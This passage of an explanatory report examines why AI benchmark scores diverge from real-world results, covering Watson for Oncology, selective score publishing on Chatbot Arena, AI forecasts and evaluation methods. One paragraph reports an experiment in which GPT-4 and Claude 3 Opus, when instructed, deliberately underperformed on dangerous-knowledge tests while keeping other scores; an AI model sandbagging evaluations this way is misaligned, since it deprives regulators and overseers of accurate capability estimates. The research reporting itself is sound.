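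People and their surroundings account for more of the gaps between benchmark and real-world performance than anything else. Thai nurses took blurred photographs in bad light, Oxford volunteers left out symptoms, Kenyan officers did not follow good advice, and programmers could not review code as fast as agents wrote it.

This explanation does not work for the chest X-ray network, which lost accuracy at other hospitals before any doctor had seen its output. It also does little to explain Watson for Oncology, since even an attentive doctor in South Korea would have received recommendations for drugs that national insurance did not cover.

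People can also make a system more useful than its score suggests. A maintainer's comments can turn a rejected patch into good code, and Levent Alpöge guided Claude towards its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The cases suggest, as a rough rule, that tests of a system working alone tend to overstate the value of its advice, which people can misunderstand or ignore, and to understate the value of its drafts, which people can correct.

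### Reasons not to find out

Commercial incentives can hide the fact that a system performs worse in use than in tests, although they do not cause the difference. IBM sold Watson for Oncology for about three years before outsiders learned how little evidence supported it. By then, the hospitals that bought it had already benefited from the publicity.

Google and OpenAI also had products to promote, but they didn't always bury bad news. Google published an unflattering account of its own system in Thai clinics, and OpenAI announced that a benchmark on which its models did well no longer meant much.

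Timing probably explains some of the difference. Google's researchers went into the clinics before the system was in wide use, when they could still change it easily. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified when its models had almost no legitimate room left to improve on it. A rigorous trial of Watson for Oncology would have tested a product that hospitals were already paying for.

### Choosing which scores to publish

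Incentives still affect the scores companies publish. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each system, assuming that the published results are an unbiased sample.

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that the organisers let some companies test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by university laboratories.

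Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained those four places by luck.

The effect grows with the number of entries. If a company enters 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 11 points, the highest score will on average be about 22 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality and style, so the company learns which kind of answer voters prefer. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine other models in between.

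Companies whose models appear more often in the Arena also collect more of the visitors' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained one version of a model without any Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. The win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the extra data gave little benefit on other tasks, so a buyer who saw only the ranking would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

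Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than rival models. They disclosed this, and the test with identical copies is convincing no matter who ran it. But they could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained.

In their review, Eriksson and colleagues found similar weaknesses elsewhere. They cite a study by Reuel and colleagues in which only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to repeat the results. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had reported how much the training data overlapped with the test questions. According to the review, companies use high scores to attract customers and investors, and researchers get more credit for a new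 model than for a careful evaluation.

Eriksson and colleagues started from well-known critical papers and followed the citations, so their review is better evidence of the range of problems than of how common they are. It also covers nothing after 2024.

The review notes that developers could also benefit from low scores, because the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and both did so while maintaining their scores on harmless tests. A developer could therefore hide a model's abilities, though the experiment doesn't show that any developer has done so.

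### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

A forecast about AI can be wrong about what systems will be able to do, how soon people will use them, or what will happen to jobs. In her promise about health care, Ginni Rometty overestimated what Watson could do and therefore how soon people would use it. Geoffrey Hinton, who advised that we stop training radiologists, expected AI to improve faster than it did and was wrong about jobs.

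More recent forecasters have published figures that others can check. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, although their median estimates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this estimate to about 75% in July. They also discussed a separate survey in which forecasters had predicted AI's progress during 2025.

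| Forecast | Subject | What happened | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Jobs | Demand for radiologists rose 26% in ten years | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Ability | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | Ability | 81% | Too fast |
| Epoch AI, 2025: some Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades | Ability | AI solved the last one within 14 months | Too slow |
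| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | Adoption | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Survey: combined revenue of the leading AI companies in 2025 | Adoption | About twice the forecast | Too slow |

The forecasters in the survey overestimated the models' coding scores but expected only half the revenue that the companies earned. Customers evidently found uses for the models despite the lower-than-expected scores. But revenue shows only that customers paid, as IBM's early customers also did.

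Faults in the benchmark caused part of the forecast error on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's later audit implied that models could legitimately score at most 83.6%. A forecast of 88% therefore required models to pass faulty tests, which forecasters could not have known. The faulty tests do not explain the error in the forecast for mid-2025, because the best model was still nine points below that limit at the time.

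### The AI Futures Project's revision

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project have changed their forecasts several times since. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for programming. The dates barely moved in August.

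In November, Lifland and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given such an AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

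Their main evidence was METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that the company's internal index of benchmark scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public report omits the evidence for this.

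METR guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. If so, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast as before, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use.

They extended the trend in several ways to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive. If the models' "research taste", roughly their skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, keeps improving at its recent rate, the date is July or September 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, limited to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

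The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own information. Employees' estimates are especially worrying, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

But the revision was more than hype, because the group's earlier model had been too cautious. It had given such a large effect by November very little chance. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already described a weakness in that model. It relied on METR's measure of the length of coding task that AI can complete, and nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated programmer. They had begun to use company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers as well.

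In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects other reactions to METR's report. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained sceptical.

These forecasts all concern what AI will be able to do, mostly inside AI companies, which can start using a new model almost immediately. AI may be able to do all white-collar work before it is actually doing all of it. Hospitals, courts and factories could take much longer to change, decades according to some researchers.

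### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, individuals deciding to use the products, and the products spreading through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods need not make products spread faster. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades.

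Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage, progress in methods. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10%, but the exam emphasises knowledge of the law, which language models have in abundance, over practical skills that are harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the hype about imminent economic change comes from mistaking progress in methods for progress in applications.

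The argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone won over by the disappointment might have misunderstood the thesis. For the same reason, the large gains of 2026 do not refute it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, makes a stronger objection, that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. If a company wants to automate a task, it can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. Managing other AIs is a task too, so theahura sees no reason any job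 should be safe.

This objection is strongest for new businesses. An established firm has to retrain its staff and redesign its procedures before it gets much from AI, but a firm that starts with AI managers would have nothing to reorganise. It could take customers from slower rivals.

It is weaker where people have to wait for results to emerge. The Swedish breast-screening trial had to follow some women for two years to see whether cancers appeared, and a better system would not have made them appear sooner. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the similar example of drug trials, which can take years however quickly AI discovers the drugs. But they treat this as a starting point and ask whether safe testing could be made faster.

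### How the argument fared in 2026

Much of the evidence from 2026 fits the idea that AI use spreads faster than its effects. Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, reports that almost 90% of companies use AI but only 6% see results, and blames the gap on how companies organise their staff. The 6% figure depends heavily on what counts as a result. Rinehart (2026), in *The AI Revolution Is Running Ahead of the Workplace*, found effects in narrow kinds of work but no transformation of the wider economy.

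Everyday life had changed even less. Lambert (2026), who works in AI and expects a revolution that could last a century, called AI "still a rounding error" in everyday life in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*. In How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a speaker at a historians' conference in November described the adoption of generative AI as so ordinary that it was boring.

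Other evidence fits the argument less well. Anthropic's revenue and the share of its code that its own models write both rose steeply in little more than a year, and mathematicians began using AI's results almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that the usual speed limits were weak in these fields because people can check the work easily and few outsiders have to give permission. But then the predicted pace depends on the field, and a single forecast of "decades" is too simple.

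Eighteen months of evidence is also too little to tell whether a change will take five years or 30, because early in either case most companies would have bought the tools and few would have benefited much from them.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He added that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's report, published four months later, is evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but a company progressing twice as fast is still some way from a complete break with the past.

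Kapoor and colleagues doubt that benchmarks can settle whether to expect a sharp acceleration, because most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks with easily checked answers. They asked agents to do open-ended research instead, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test as models improve. If reviewers start to accept the papers, the case for a sharp acceleration will be much stronger.

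### Trials in the place of use

The cases offer some evidence about which methods reveal a gap between benchmark results and real-world performance before it becomes expensive. Randomised trials have the best record because their results have contradicted what people would otherwise have believed. METR's trial showed that developers had misjudged their own speed. In Nairobi, reviewers of the clinical notes saw clear improvements, but the trial that tracked patients found no clear effect on their health.

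*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for these trials. Researchers should keep the same version of the model throughout and check whether people in the comparison group are secretly using AI. If colleagues are likely to share a tool, researchers should assign whole teams to use it or not. For new claims, the guidelines set a statistical significance threshold of 0.005, stricter than the 0.05 used in many fields.

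Nobody has tested whether trials that follow all 33 give more reliable answers, but there is evidence for one of the practices behind them, data sharing. The paper cites research showing that results are more reproducible in journals that require it. Sharing also lets others find mistakes, and in fields that require it, about a quarter of articles were found to have significant coding errors.

The main drawback of trials is that they take months to run and publish, so a buyer can rarely find a completed one of the latest model. OpenAI has since retired the model in the Oxford study, for example. Older trials are still useful if the problem they found lies with people or procedures, because a new model won't necessarily fix it.

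### Publishing every answer

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that developers publish each model's answer to each question along with the total score. The same researchers have built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

Such records can expose faults that an average hides. If weak models tend to get a question right and strong models tend to get it wrong, the official answer may be wrong. If models' results on two halves of a test barely correlate, the halves may be measuring different abilities, and a single total makes little sense. OpenEval used its records to find poor questions and benchmarks that did not match their stated purpose.

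OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks also show the value of looking at individual tasks, since the total scores didn't show that so many were broken. But a test with no bad questions can still measure the wrong thing, and these checks can't show whether a tool will help anyone at work. Publishing questions also makes them more likely to end up in training data. OpenEval treats this risk as manageable, whereas the Remote Labor Index keeps almost all its projects private.

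Singh and colleagues propose that leaderboard organisers permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each company to testing about three versions at a time. Their experiment with identical copies suggests that publishing every score would remove a source of error, because a company could no longer discard its unlucky results.

### Records from real use

Companies and regulators also collect records once a system is in use, but those records can mislead as badly as a benchmark. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines self-driving cars. California required companies testing them to report every "disengagement", when the self-driving system stopped controlling the car. People have used these reports to compare companies, although the state did not design them for that.

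Suppose one company drives a million miles in quiet suburbs and reports 20 disengagements, while another drives 100,000 miles in a crowded city centre and reports ten. The second company has five times as many disengagements per mile, but its cars may be better and its streets harder to drive.

A fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers has to account for driving conditions as well as miles driven. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with estimates for human drivers. This is much stronger evidence than a raw count, though it depends on Waymo's own data and on how well the researchers matched the roads. Deaths and serious injuries are so rare that proving a difference can take hundreds of millions of miles.

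Lin and colleagues want evaluators to state, before interpreting any records, the ability they are judging, the outcome they will count, the conditions of use and the comparison. IBM's announcement that its products had supported the care of 84,000 patients would not have met this requirement because it gave no outcome and no comparison.

### Deciding what to measure

Holmes and colleagues would start even earlier, by asking the people affected what a system should achieve. Their method produces a short document listing these goals, the conditions in which people will use the system and the evidence that would show whether it is working. In their example of a railway operator, the evaluators would interview hiring managers and personnel staff before choosing any measure.

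The method is cheap and sensible, but Holmes and colleagues offer only a worked example, with no evidence that organisations make better purchases after using it. The Copenhagen hospital that compared Watson's advice with its own oncologists' decisions provides a little evidence. Before buying anything, the hospital learned from the low agreement that the product did not suit its way of treating cancer, although the comparison could not show who was right.
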